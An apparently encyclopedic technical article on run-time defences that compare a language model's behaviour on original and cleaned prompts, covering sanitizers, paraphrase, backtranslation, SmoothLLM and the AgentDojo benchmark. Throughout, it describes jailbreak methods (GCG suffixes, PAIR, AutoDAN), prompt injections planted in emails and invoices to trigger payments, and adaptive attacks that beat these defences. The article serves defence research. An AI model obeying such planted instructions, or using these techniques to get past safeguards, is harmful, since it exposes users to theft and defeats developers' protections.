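# Counterfactual clean prompts in run-time defences of language models

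## What a clean prompt is and how defences use one

A counterfactual clean prompt, or clean prompt, is a language model's input with a suspected harmful influence removed. Several defences that run while a model is in use depend on one. Typically, the defence runs the model on both the original input and the clean version, and treats a difference between the runs as evidence of what drove the model's behaviour. Most problems with these methods arise because the defence has to make the clean version itself, usually from text that an attacker may have written.

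Given a prompt, a large language model produces a likely continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to outside functions. To read an inbox or send a message, for example, the model writes a structured request called a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the prompt as text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email thus end up in one string. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that models have no formal way to tell instructions from data within that string.

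Two kinds of attack exploit this. In a jailbreak, the user words a prompt so that the model does what its developer meant it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attack defeats: the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. The difference affects how a defence can clean a prompt, because it can trust the user's request in an injection but has to treat the whole prompt as suspect in a jailbreak.

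Criminals already use injections. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that another company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

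### The common scheme

In this section, *x* is the received input and *f*(*x*) is what the model does with it, including any tool calls. A sanitizer *S*, which may be a simple program or another language model, turns *x* into the clean prompt *S*(*x*). The defence obtains *f*(*S*(*x*)), and most designs compare it with *f*(*x*). The defence then decides whether to let the output through, block a tool call, or refuse. A comparison run is a run on altered input that is used only for this comparison.

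Some defences skip the comparison and answer from *S*(*x*) alone. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) locates the tokens in a long document that look like an injected instruction, removes them, and passes the rest to the model that serves the user. That model's input no longer contains the attack if the cleaning worked, but it is also missing any text that was removed by mistake.

Other defences act on *f*(*x*) and keep *S*(*x*) as a reference. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, using tool outputs in softened language as the reference. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini completed 67.0% of attacked tasks when the softened text was only a reference, and 54.4% when the agent had to act on that text directly. No attack succeeded in either arrangement, so the gap comes from details lost in cleaning, such as a parameter that a tool call needed. Using a reference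 requires an extra run, and the original run still reads the attack in full, so safety depends on the comparison catching whatever the attack caused.

A third use is voting. The defence makes many altered versions of the prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority, so no single version has to be right. If each of 11 versions neutralises an attack with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a majority will do so with probability of about 0.92. Independence is a strong assumption, because an attack may survive one alteration for a reason that applies to all of them, in which case voting doesn't stop it.

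Any comparison must also account for chance. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) alter parts of a prompt to find out which of them give the output some property, such as toxicity. They note that the output may change even when a system is run again on the same input. A single changed answer therefore proves little, and the comparison should test whether changing the input altered the probability of the behaviour. A defence with one comparison run estimates that probability from one sample. Tool calls are easier to compare than prose, because a bank transfer either appears in a run or doesn't, whereas two harmless summaries of the same email will nearly always differ in wording.

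### The missing original

In a benchmark, researchers have the true clean prompt because they write it themselves. They put the attack in a marked slot in a harmless email, and can empty the slot to recover the original. A deployed system receives only one version of the email, with no marked slot and no record of what it would have contained without tampering.

He and colleagues explain why this gap is hard to close. They define an ideal operation that leaves all the evidence in a tool output and removes only its power to steer the agent, and they treat it as a purely conceptual baseline. To build the clean prompt by removing the passages that made a suspicious tool call likely, a defence would already have to know what drove the call, which is what the comparison is meant to establish. A working defence therefore has to clean by a general rule, fixed before it looks at any particular call.

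A clean prompt built by such a rule has to remove the attack, keep the task, and stay outside the attacker's control. The sanitizer reads *x*, so anyone who wrote part of *x* can influence its output. If the sanitizer is a language model, planted text can give instructions to it as well as to the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model to judge whether attacks succeeded in their evaluation, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. A fixed program won't follow instructions planted in *x*, but an attacker who learns its rule can write an attack that evades it.

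A sanitizer has to remove the attack while keeping the task, and these goals conflict. Replacing every input with the same harmless sentence would remove every attack, but it would also remove every task. Any less drastic method has to separate instructions from data, and Geng and colleagues observe that there is no clear boundary between the two, unlike in older kinds of input sanitization such as those against database attacks. A sanitizer that deleted all outside instructions would also interfere with legitimate work, because some of them are useful. *StepGuard* (2026) includes tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which some third-party instructions help with the user's task. He and colleagues exclude an extreme case from their threat model, in which the user tells the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that the attacker can edit. The attack and the task are then the same text, so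 no clean version exists.

He and colleagues measured a tradeoff between blocking attacks and completing tasks. With their cleaning at its weakest level, the agent completed 76.5% of tasks when it wasn't under attack, but 12.2% of attacks succeeded. At the next level, no attacks succeeded and task completion fell to 70.6%.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a general version. Let *h*(*x*) be a score for how harmful the model's response to *x* is, and call a prompt safe if its score lies below a threshold τ. Assume that *h* varies continuously, and that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Then no sanitizer can have all three of these properties:

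- it is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, *S*(*x*) = *x*;
- it makes every prompt safe, *h*(*S*(*x*)) < τ.

The proof starts with a point *z* that is on the edge of the safe region but outside it, which exists because the space is connected. Some sequence of safe prompts *x*₁, *x*₂, … approaches *z*, and the sanitizer leaves each of them unchanged. By continuity, *S*(*z*) is the limit of *S*(*x*ₙ) = *x*ₙ, which is *z*. The sanitizer therefore leaves *z* unchanged too, although its score is exactly τ, not below it. The result still holds if the sanitizer may reword safe prompts, provided the rewording doesn't change their harm scores.

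It is unclear how much this limits a real defence. Real prompts are strings of separate tokens, and a sanitizer that deletes a sentence whenever a detector fires need not be continuous. The basic theorem also guarantees only a borderline failure. To show that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts remains, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that harm rises steeply near the edge. They state that their theorems do not cover output filters or systems that may reject an input. The theorem thus applies to defences that answer from *S*(*x*) alone, and does not settle what a defence can achieve by comparing two runs and blocking a call.

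### An invoice with a planted request

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to email and a bank account to summarise an email about an invoice. The email gives the supplier, the amount and the due date, but an attacker has also planted a sentence in it requesting a transfer to the attacker's account. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar real campaign, which the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, with fake invoices of around $88,000. The emails contained an ordinary lure for the human reader and a hidden instruction for any AI agent that processed the message.

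The assistant proposes a transfer when given the original input. The defence is meant to determine whether the user's request or the email caused that proposal, and it can alter the input in at least three ways to do so.

The sanitizer can delete the planted sentence and leave the rest. The comparison run should then produce a summary and no transfer. Since the transfer depended on the deleted sentence, the defence blocks it. This works only if the sanitizer finds the right sentence. If it deletes the due date instead, the transfer appears in both runs and looks legitimate.

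A defence can leave the email alone and replace the user's request with an unrelated one that needs no tools, such as naming the language in which the email is written. *MELON* (2025) uses this method. The replacement request doesn't involve money, so if the model also attempts a transfer in the comparison run, the instruction must come from the email. Strictly speaking, this input is the reverse of a clean prompt, because it removes the trusted part and keeps the suspect one. Its advantage is that the defence doesn't need to know where in the email the attack is.

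The defence can also paraphrase the email. This should preserve the supplier, amount and date while breaking an attack that depends on an exact string of characters. But the planted sentence in this example is a plain request, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve too. The transfer may well appear in both runs, in which case the defence would allow it.

We can interpret the results by comparing the attack with an honest case in which the user did ask the assistant to pay the invoice.

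| Altered input | Transfer in the comparison run if the planted sentence caused it | Transfer in the comparison run if the user asked for it | Agreement between the runs suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sentence deleted | No | Yes | Safety |
| User's request replaced | Yes | No | An attack |
| Email paraphrased | No, if the attack depended on exact wording; otherwise often yes | Yes | Safety, if the paraphrase disabled the attack |

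Agreement between the original and clean runs therefore has opposite meanings in different defences. If a defence cleans the suspect text and a tool call still appears, the user's request supports the call, and the defence allows it. If a defence replaces the user's request instead, only the suspect text supports a call that still appears, so the defence blocks it. An attacker therefore tries to make the malicious call appear in both runs when the defence cleans the text, but only in the original run when it replaces the request.

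### AgentDojo and its metrics

Most of the tests of injection defences for agents use AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals such as sending money to a certain account. Each security case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same setting, and every such pair is included. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which gives 240 cases, and the four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 cases. The attack text sits in slots inside realistic content that an outsider could plausibly control. When the slots contain no attacks, the same tasks measure ordinary performance. After each run,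 fixed program code checks the state of the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the money was sent.

Case counts differ between papers because the benchmark has grown. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fixed faults, dropped weak tasks and added new attack goals in *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and much of that work was merged into the original. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, while He and colleagues started from 944 and kept 882. Because the sets of cases differ, small differences between percentages in different papers mean little.

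Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Many defence papers add the false positive rate, the share of harmless tasks in which the defence intervenes.

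An attack success rate means little without utility figures, since an agent that stops at the first doubtful word is hard to hijack. In tests by He and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a trained injection detector cut the average attack success rate across four kinds of attack from 16.9% to 3.6%. It also cut benign utility from 57.6% to 32.6%, and utility under attack from 42.7% to 15.6%.

### Static and adaptive attacks

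A static attack is a text that someone wrote before the defence existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the defence by repeatedly trying a text, observing how the system responds, keeping what works and changing the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many papers still report results only for the attacks that came with AgentDojo.

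Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading low reported attack success can be. They took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 human participants. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the defences. Two of the 12 were prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and spotlighting, which separates trusted text from untrusted with special markers. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time against both.

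These attackers could query the defended system many times, and in some tests they saw a detector's confidence score. A criminal may have neither advantage. He and colleagues distinguish a realistic attacker, who knows neither the defence nor the user's task and cannot watch the session, from an adaptive one who knows everything. The attackers' advantages weaken the results as evidence about real attacks, but only partly, because attacks developed on one task or model can work on others. An attacker can therefore practise on one system before attacking another. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers developed attacks on a sample of AgentDojo's workspace tasks against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On workspace tasks they had held back, the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. They also worked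 in the other three settings, for which they had not been designed. A later public contest, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, drew more than 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and produced at least one success against each. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones.

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed. CAISI's testers repeated their attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 tries, so some must have failed every time while others succeeded after a few failures. A defence whose sanitizer or comparison run involves randomness is vulnerable to the same tactic, because the attacker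 can keep sending emails until one gets through.

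## Rewriting a jailbreak prompt: paraphrase and backtranslation

A jailbreak prompt has no trusted part, so a defence can have another language model reword all of it and pass only the new wording to the target model, which serves the user. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested this paraphrase defence against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated attack that appends a 20-token suffix to a harmful request. The attack adjusts the suffix over 500 steps, using the model's gradients and random search, to make the model comply instead of refusing. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

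GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased the prompts, with a one-line instruction and a limit of 100 tokens. The targets were three small open models, Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Alpaca-7B. The program had optimised the suffixes for the first two. This defence makes no comparison run, because the target receives only the paraphrase. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Target model | Request with suffix | The same, paraphrased | Request without suffix |
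|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed the effect of the suffix. Vicuna refuses most harmful requests that have no suffix, so it went back to refusing most of them. Alpaca complies with nearly all such requests, so paraphrasing helped it little. Its compliance rate fell slightly below 95% because GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, and Alpaca then received the refusal as its input. An attack therefore has to get past the safety training of both the paraphrasing model and the target model.

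On AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality on ordinary instructions, paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the drop may have occurred because GPT-3.5-turbo occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing is most realistic for prompts that a detector has already flagged, where the user would still get an answer after a false alarm, though a somewhat worse one.

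An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat as the paraphraser and optimised a string that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an attack suffix. They needed the model's weights to do this, and they expected the attack to be harder if the paraphraser's weights and instructions were secret.

### Retokenization and perplexity filtering

Jain and colleagues tested two alternatives on the same attack. One, retokenization, keeps the text the same but changes how it splits into tokens, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The tokenizer normally builds long tokens by merging short ones, and the defence skips a random share of the merges. Skipping 40% of them cut attack success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but didn't help on Falcon-7B. It also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no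 suffix from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse properly tokenized requests but carries over poorly to unusual splits.

A perplexity filter doesn't produce a clean prompt at all. It measures how improbable a language model finds the text, and rejects the prompt if the score is too high. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the score is the average negative log-probability of each token given those before it:

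log perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest score of any harmful request without a suffix. The filter caught nearly every GCG prompt, because their random-looking suffixes are very improbable text. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in ten-token windows. An attacker can optimise a suffix to be probable as well as effective, but the optimisers of 2023 did badly when given both goals. The best compromise, a ten-token suffix, succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time.

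### Why fluent jailbreaks survive rewording

A GCG suffix works because of its exact tokens, which a paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce. However, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found that these seemingly meaningless suffixes often carry some meaning. When Vicuna-13B paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, the suffix became a readable instruction in 83 cases, such as a demand for a certain output format, a cheerful tone or a role-play. In the other 17, it disappeared or fitted no category. Human evaluators then saw a model's answer to one GCG prompt beside paraphrases of two, and picked the right paraphrase 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Paraphrasing therefore often restates the attack in ordinary language, and the defence then depends on the target model refusing the paraphrased prompt.

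Other jailbreaks are in ordinary language from the start. PAIR, for example, uses an attacking model that writes a persuasive prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. The result may be a story in which crime is legal, or a false professional justification. That framing is part of the prompt's meaning, so a good paraphrase keeps it. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which PAIR cast GPT-3.5-turbo as a criminal mastermind planning a robbery. The paraphrase changed "mastermind" to "strategist" but kept the role, the task and the instruction to begin by agreeing, and the model supplied the plan.

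Ji and colleagues tested paraphrasing on Vicuna-13B, using attacks prepared against the undefended model. A single paraphrase cut the success rate from 100% to 20% for GCG, but only to 36% for PAIR and 50% for AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

### Backtranslation

Wang and colleagues start from the target's answer instead of the prompt. In the notation of the previous section, *f* is the target model and *x* the received prompt, and a second model *B* guesses what request an answer was responding to. The defence has four steps:

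1. The target answers the prompt, giving *O* = *f*(*x*). If *O* is a refusal, the system returns a standard refusal and stops.
2. The second model infers a request from the answer, *x*′ = *B*(*O*). Its instructions tell it to give the most harmful request if several would fit.
3. The system checks that *x*′ really fits the answer, by computing the average log-probability that the target assigns to the first tokens of *O* given *x*′. If this is below a threshold, the system discards *x*′ and returns *O*.
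4. The target answers *x*′. If it refuses, the system returns the standard refusal. Otherwise it returns the original answer *O*.

The inferred request is the clean prompt here, and running the model on it is a comparison run because the user never sees the output. In the robbery example, the second model read the plan and inferred a bare request to steal from a high-value target, and GPT-3.5-turbo refused that request.

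The attacker writes *x* directly but influences *O* only through the target model. To be useful to the attacker, an answer must contain the harmful material, but it need not repeat the story that got the model to produce it. A request reconstructed from the answer therefore tends to lose the disguise and keep the intent. The method also relies on the target's existing tendency to refuse, rather than using it as a classifier. When Wang and colleagues instead had Vicuna-13B rate the harmfulness of its own answers, 68% of PAIR attacks still succeeded.

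The tests used 50 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates, converted from the reported defence success rates. PAP, the last attack in the table, rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. The adaptive PAIR attack refined its prompts against the whole defended system, while the static version refined them against the undefended model.

| Attack | Target model | No defence | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
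|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, static | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 16% | 2% |
| AutoDAN, static | Vicuna-13B | 96% | 70% | 4% |
| PAIR, static | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 20% | 6% |
| PAIR, adaptive | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 96% | 44% |
| PAIR, adaptive | Llama-2-13B | 36% | 46% | 6% |
| PAIR, adaptive | GPT-3.5-turbo | 64% | 36% | 24% |
| PAP, static | GPT-3.5-turbo | 92% | 62% | 30% |

Paraphrasing gave no protection against adaptive PAIR on two of the three targets. Backtranslation did better throughout, though an adaptive attacker still succeeded against Vicuna nearly half the time. The results in every column look somewhat better than they should because, outside the PAP test, an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the maximum harm score of 10. A partly harmful answer therefore counted as a successful defence.

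The fit check in step 3 exists because a bad guess can make the system refuse a harmless prompt. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions scored out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.80 to 6.11 without the check and to 6.34 with it. If a guess fails the check, the system releases the original answer, so an attacker could try to elicit answers that lead the second model to guess badly. Wang and colleagues didn't try this or optimise GCG or AutoDAN against the complete defence, but they say that answers in cipher may defeat the second model. Backtranslation roughly doubled the response time on harmless questions, from 42 to 87 seconds in their set-up. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds.

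### Voting over several rewordings

Ji and colleagues also rewrite the prompt, but they use several rewrites. Their method, semantic smoothing, runs the target model on each altered copy, takes a majority vote on whether to refuse, and returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority. Earlier voting methods randomly altered characters in each copy, which can make an ordinary question unreadable. Semantic smoothing instead uses seven changes meant to preserve meaning: correcting spelling, changing verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting.

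The changes work better against different attacks. Spelling correction alters much of a GCG suffix but leaves a fluent role-play almost untouched. Summarising can remove the fictional setting and keep the request. On Vicuna-13B, voting over summaries let through 28% of static PAIR attacks, compared with 52% for voting over spelling-corrected copies. But summaries lose details from legitimate prompts. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a detailed film review in English, all in lower case, and the summary dropped the requirement for English. With summaries, Vicuna satisfied 29.1% of the constraints in an instruction-following test, down from 46.8%.

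Voting over several paraphrases of a prompt blocked fluent attacks about as well as using a single paraphrase. Voting let through 40% of static PAIR attacks and 52% of AutoDAN attacks. The comparison is rough because a different model wrote the single paraphrase, but the result is what one would expect if the paraphrases tend to fail on the same attacks.

Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the changes for each prompt. It learned to favour summarising and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. On Vicuna, the success rate of static attacks fell to 2% for GCG, 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN, while instruction-following dropped only from 46.8% to 44.2%. The network had trained on GCG and PAIR prompts, so AutoDAN is the fairer test. On Llama-2-7B, instruction-following fell further, from 44.7% to 31.1%. When the attacks were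 adapted to the defence, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time on Vicuna and AutoDAN 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defence.

In *AutoJailbreak*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) made the same division by hand. A language model labels each prompt as harmless, as carrying a suffix, or as malicious in meaning. The system treats suffixes with spelling correction and random deletion, and it treats malicious framings by summarising the prompt and rewriting it based on the user's apparent intent. In both designs, choosing the right cleaning method depends on interpreting the attacker's text correctly, so the attacker can also try to manipulate that choice.

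### Does a plain request help the model refuse?

A faithful paraphrase of a jailbreak prompt still makes the harmful request, but without the disguise. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests in plain language, so removing the disguise should be enough. Jain and colleagues' results on Vicuna are consistent with this reasoning, and their results on Alpaca show that the defence depends on the target model already refusing the plain version. Wang and colleagues state the same assumption for backtranslation.

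More recent evidence suggests that rewording can also make models less likely to refuse a plain request. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six open models paraphrase unsafe questions from XSTest, a set of plainly worded safe and unsafe questions, before answering them. Five of the six models accepted more of the unsafe questions after paraphrasing. The acceptance rate rose from 7.5% to 31.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 11.1% to 21.0% on Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and colleagues explain that paraphrasing often preserves harmful intent, but that alone would not raise the acceptance rate, so the paraphrases must also have weakened some of the cues that normally trigger a refusal.

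These questions had no disguise to remove, so the experiment measures only the harm paraphrasing can do. Against a real jailbreak, the net effect depends on whether the rewording removes more of the disguise than of the warning signs. Backtranslation is safer in this respect because its extra run can add a refusal but can't produce a new harmful answer. If the target accepts the inferred request, the system returns the answer the undefended model already gave.

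### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The targets in the early experiments were weak by current standards, and later tests of paraphrasing gave mixed results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) instructed each target to reword role-play and encoded prompts to remove adversarial framing. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. With 20 prompts per model, the rise is only two extra successes, and the automatic scoring sometimes mistook refusals for successes. The fall on Llama is too large to be chance, but faulty scoring may account for part of it. Simply adding a reminder to refuse harmful requests worked as well on Llama and much better on Mistral, where attack success fell to 10%.

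These defences seem to harm ordinary use more than they did in 2023. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81% to 64%. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow exact instructions, accuracy fell from 75% to 18%, presumably because the rewording lost or changed the instructions. Retokenization did similar damage. The perplexity filter left accuracy on the mathematics problems unchanged, but with it every model fully refused more than 40% of harmless everyday queries, far above the 6% to 9% that Jain and colleagues found.

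Google has also considered paraphrasing as a defence against injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports no loss of quality on harmless prompts, where the average text-quality score was 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without. But an assistant can't start work on an email until it has been paraphrased, and a paraphraser that detects an attack may return a refusal instead of the email. Paraphrasing is also a weak probe in agents, as the invoice example showed.

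Broader comparisons found no single best defence. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 attacks and 9 defences on 49 models, and the defences typically cut attack success by a third to a half. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) also tested combinations, drawing on 15 defences. It gave each attack 5 to 80 attempts at a harmful goal and counted the goal as reached if any attempt worked. Under this stricter count, the perplexity filter alone reduced attack success by an average of 19.2%, while WildGuard, a model trained to classify harmful prompts, reduced it by 79.9%. The reminder that did well in Niloy and Rahaman's small test, where each prompt had one attempt, reduced it by 18.1%.

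Adding the perplexity filter helped a weak classifier more than a strong group of classifiers. Adding it to the small classifier Prompt Guard 2 raised the reduction in attack success from 54.0% to 69.6%, but adding it to a group of three classifiers raised the reduction only from 94.2% to 95.4% and further lowered answer quality. Luo and Han's most secure combination used two classifiers on the prompt, a reminder, and three classifiers on the answer. It reduced attack success by 97.4% on the two older models used for selection, by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini, and by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the two newer models, it also rejected about 8% of harmless questions chosen to sound dangerous. Luo and Han selected attacks that succeeded against undefended models and didn't adapt them to the defences, so these figures don't show how well the combinations would resist the kind of attacker that defeated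 most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study.

Luo and Han didn't test paraphrasing, semantic smoothing or backtranslation. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves them out of its comparison, and describes most existing defences as static. The omission matters for backtranslation, because Luo and Han's figures suggest that it might still be useful. With 36 attempts per goal, plainly worded harmful requests succeeded for 8% of goals on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4, while an attack that hides the request inside a template succeeded for 98% and 60%. If a second model could recover the hidden requests from the answers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 would probably refuse most of them.

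## Damaging or deleting parts of the prompt: SmoothLLM and erase-and-check

Paraphrasing relies on a language model to rewrite the prompt, and an attacker can target that model too. A simple program can instead damage or delete parts of the text without interpreting it. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, two defences from 2023, do this, and each has a mathematical guarantee against attacks of a certain form.

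Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the finding that GCG suffixes are fragile. The suffixes worked on Vicuna 98% of the time and on Llama 2 about half the time, but random changes to 10% of a suffix's characters could bring success below 1%. A deployed system doesn't know where a suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM makes changes throughout the prompt:

1. The program makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly alters a share *q* of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing characters for random ones, or overwrite one unbroken stretch (a patch).
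2. The target model answers every copy.
3. A judge labels each answer harmful or safe. In the GCG tests, the judge was a list of phrases typical of refusals, and any answer without one counted as harmful.
4. The system takes a majority vote on the labels and returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

If the harmful answers win the vote, the user receives one of them. A system with a reliable judge could withhold that answer, so the vote matters most when the judge is unreliable.

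The idea comes from randomised smoothing, a method for image classifiers. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the majority label provably stays the same if an attacker changes the image only slightly. Semantic smoothing, a later variant by Ji and colleagues, rewords copies of the prompt instead.

### The probability of a safe vote

Let α be the probability that the model answers one altered copy safely. The program alters the copies independently, so the number of safe answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly *t* safe answers is C(*N*, *t*) α*ᵗ*(1 − α)*ᴺ*⁻*ᵗ*, where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose which *t* copies are safe. A tie counts as safe, so the vote is safe if at least half the answers are:

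Pr(safe vote) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α*ᵗ*(1 − α)*ᴺ*⁻*ᵗ*, summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*

With five copies and α = 0.8, the probabilities of three, four and five safe answers are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the vote is safe about 94% of the time. With α = 0.2, they are 0.051, 0.006 and 0.0003, so the vote is safe about 6% of the time. Voting therefore makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, so adding many copies helps only if α is above one half.

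To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, *s* of them in the suffix, and the program swaps *M* characters chosen at random. The probability that exactly *i* of the swaps land in the suffix is

C(*s*, *i*) C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*).

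Summing over all *i* ≥ *k* gives α, apart from a small correction because a random replacement sometimes matches the original character. The formula printed in *SmoothLLM* mistakenly has C(*M*, *i*) in place of C(*s*, *i*). If a prompt has four characters, three of them in the suffix, a single swap lands in the suffix with probability 3/4, but the printed formula gives 1/4. A later certificate in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) has the correct version.

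The result is sensitive to *k*. The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt swaps 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes disable the attack (*k* = 8), α is about 0.8, and five copies give a safe vote about 94% of the time. If it takes 11 changes (*k* = 11), α is about 0.22, and the vote is safe only 7% of the time.

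A deployed system has to estimate α for each prompt from the votes. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) calculate that, with a standard two-sided 95% confidence interval, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to show that α exceeds one half. With five copies, the interval's lower limit is only 0.48.

### SmoothLLM in tests

In the original tests, SmoothLLM with swaps and more than six copies cut GCG's success rate below 1% on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. Robey and colleagues also compared defences on a standard set of harmful requests, with SmoothLLM using ten copies and altering 5% of the characters. The table gives the attack success rates.

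| Target model | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The perplexity filter matched SmoothLLM against GCG but did worse against PAIR, whose average success rate fell from 53% to 36% with the filter and to 21% with SmoothLLM. PAIR's fluent prompts usually remain readable after a few characters are changed, so it makes sense that SmoothLLM stopped fewer of them than of GCG's prompts.

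GCG needs gradients, and SmoothLLM's random character changes don't provide any, so GCG can't attack the defence directly. Robey and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes against a differentiable imitation of SmoothLLM and transferred them to the real one. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. The test covers only one way of adapting an attack, and gives little evidence of how SmoothLLM would perform against an attacker who searches for fluent prompts that survive the changes.

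The vote rarely causes problems on harmless prompts, but the user gets an answer to a damaged question. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two-choice questions, so guessing scores 50%. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, patches lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. Swaps, which worked better against GCG, lowered it to 64.3% on Llama 2 and 66.1% on Vicuna.

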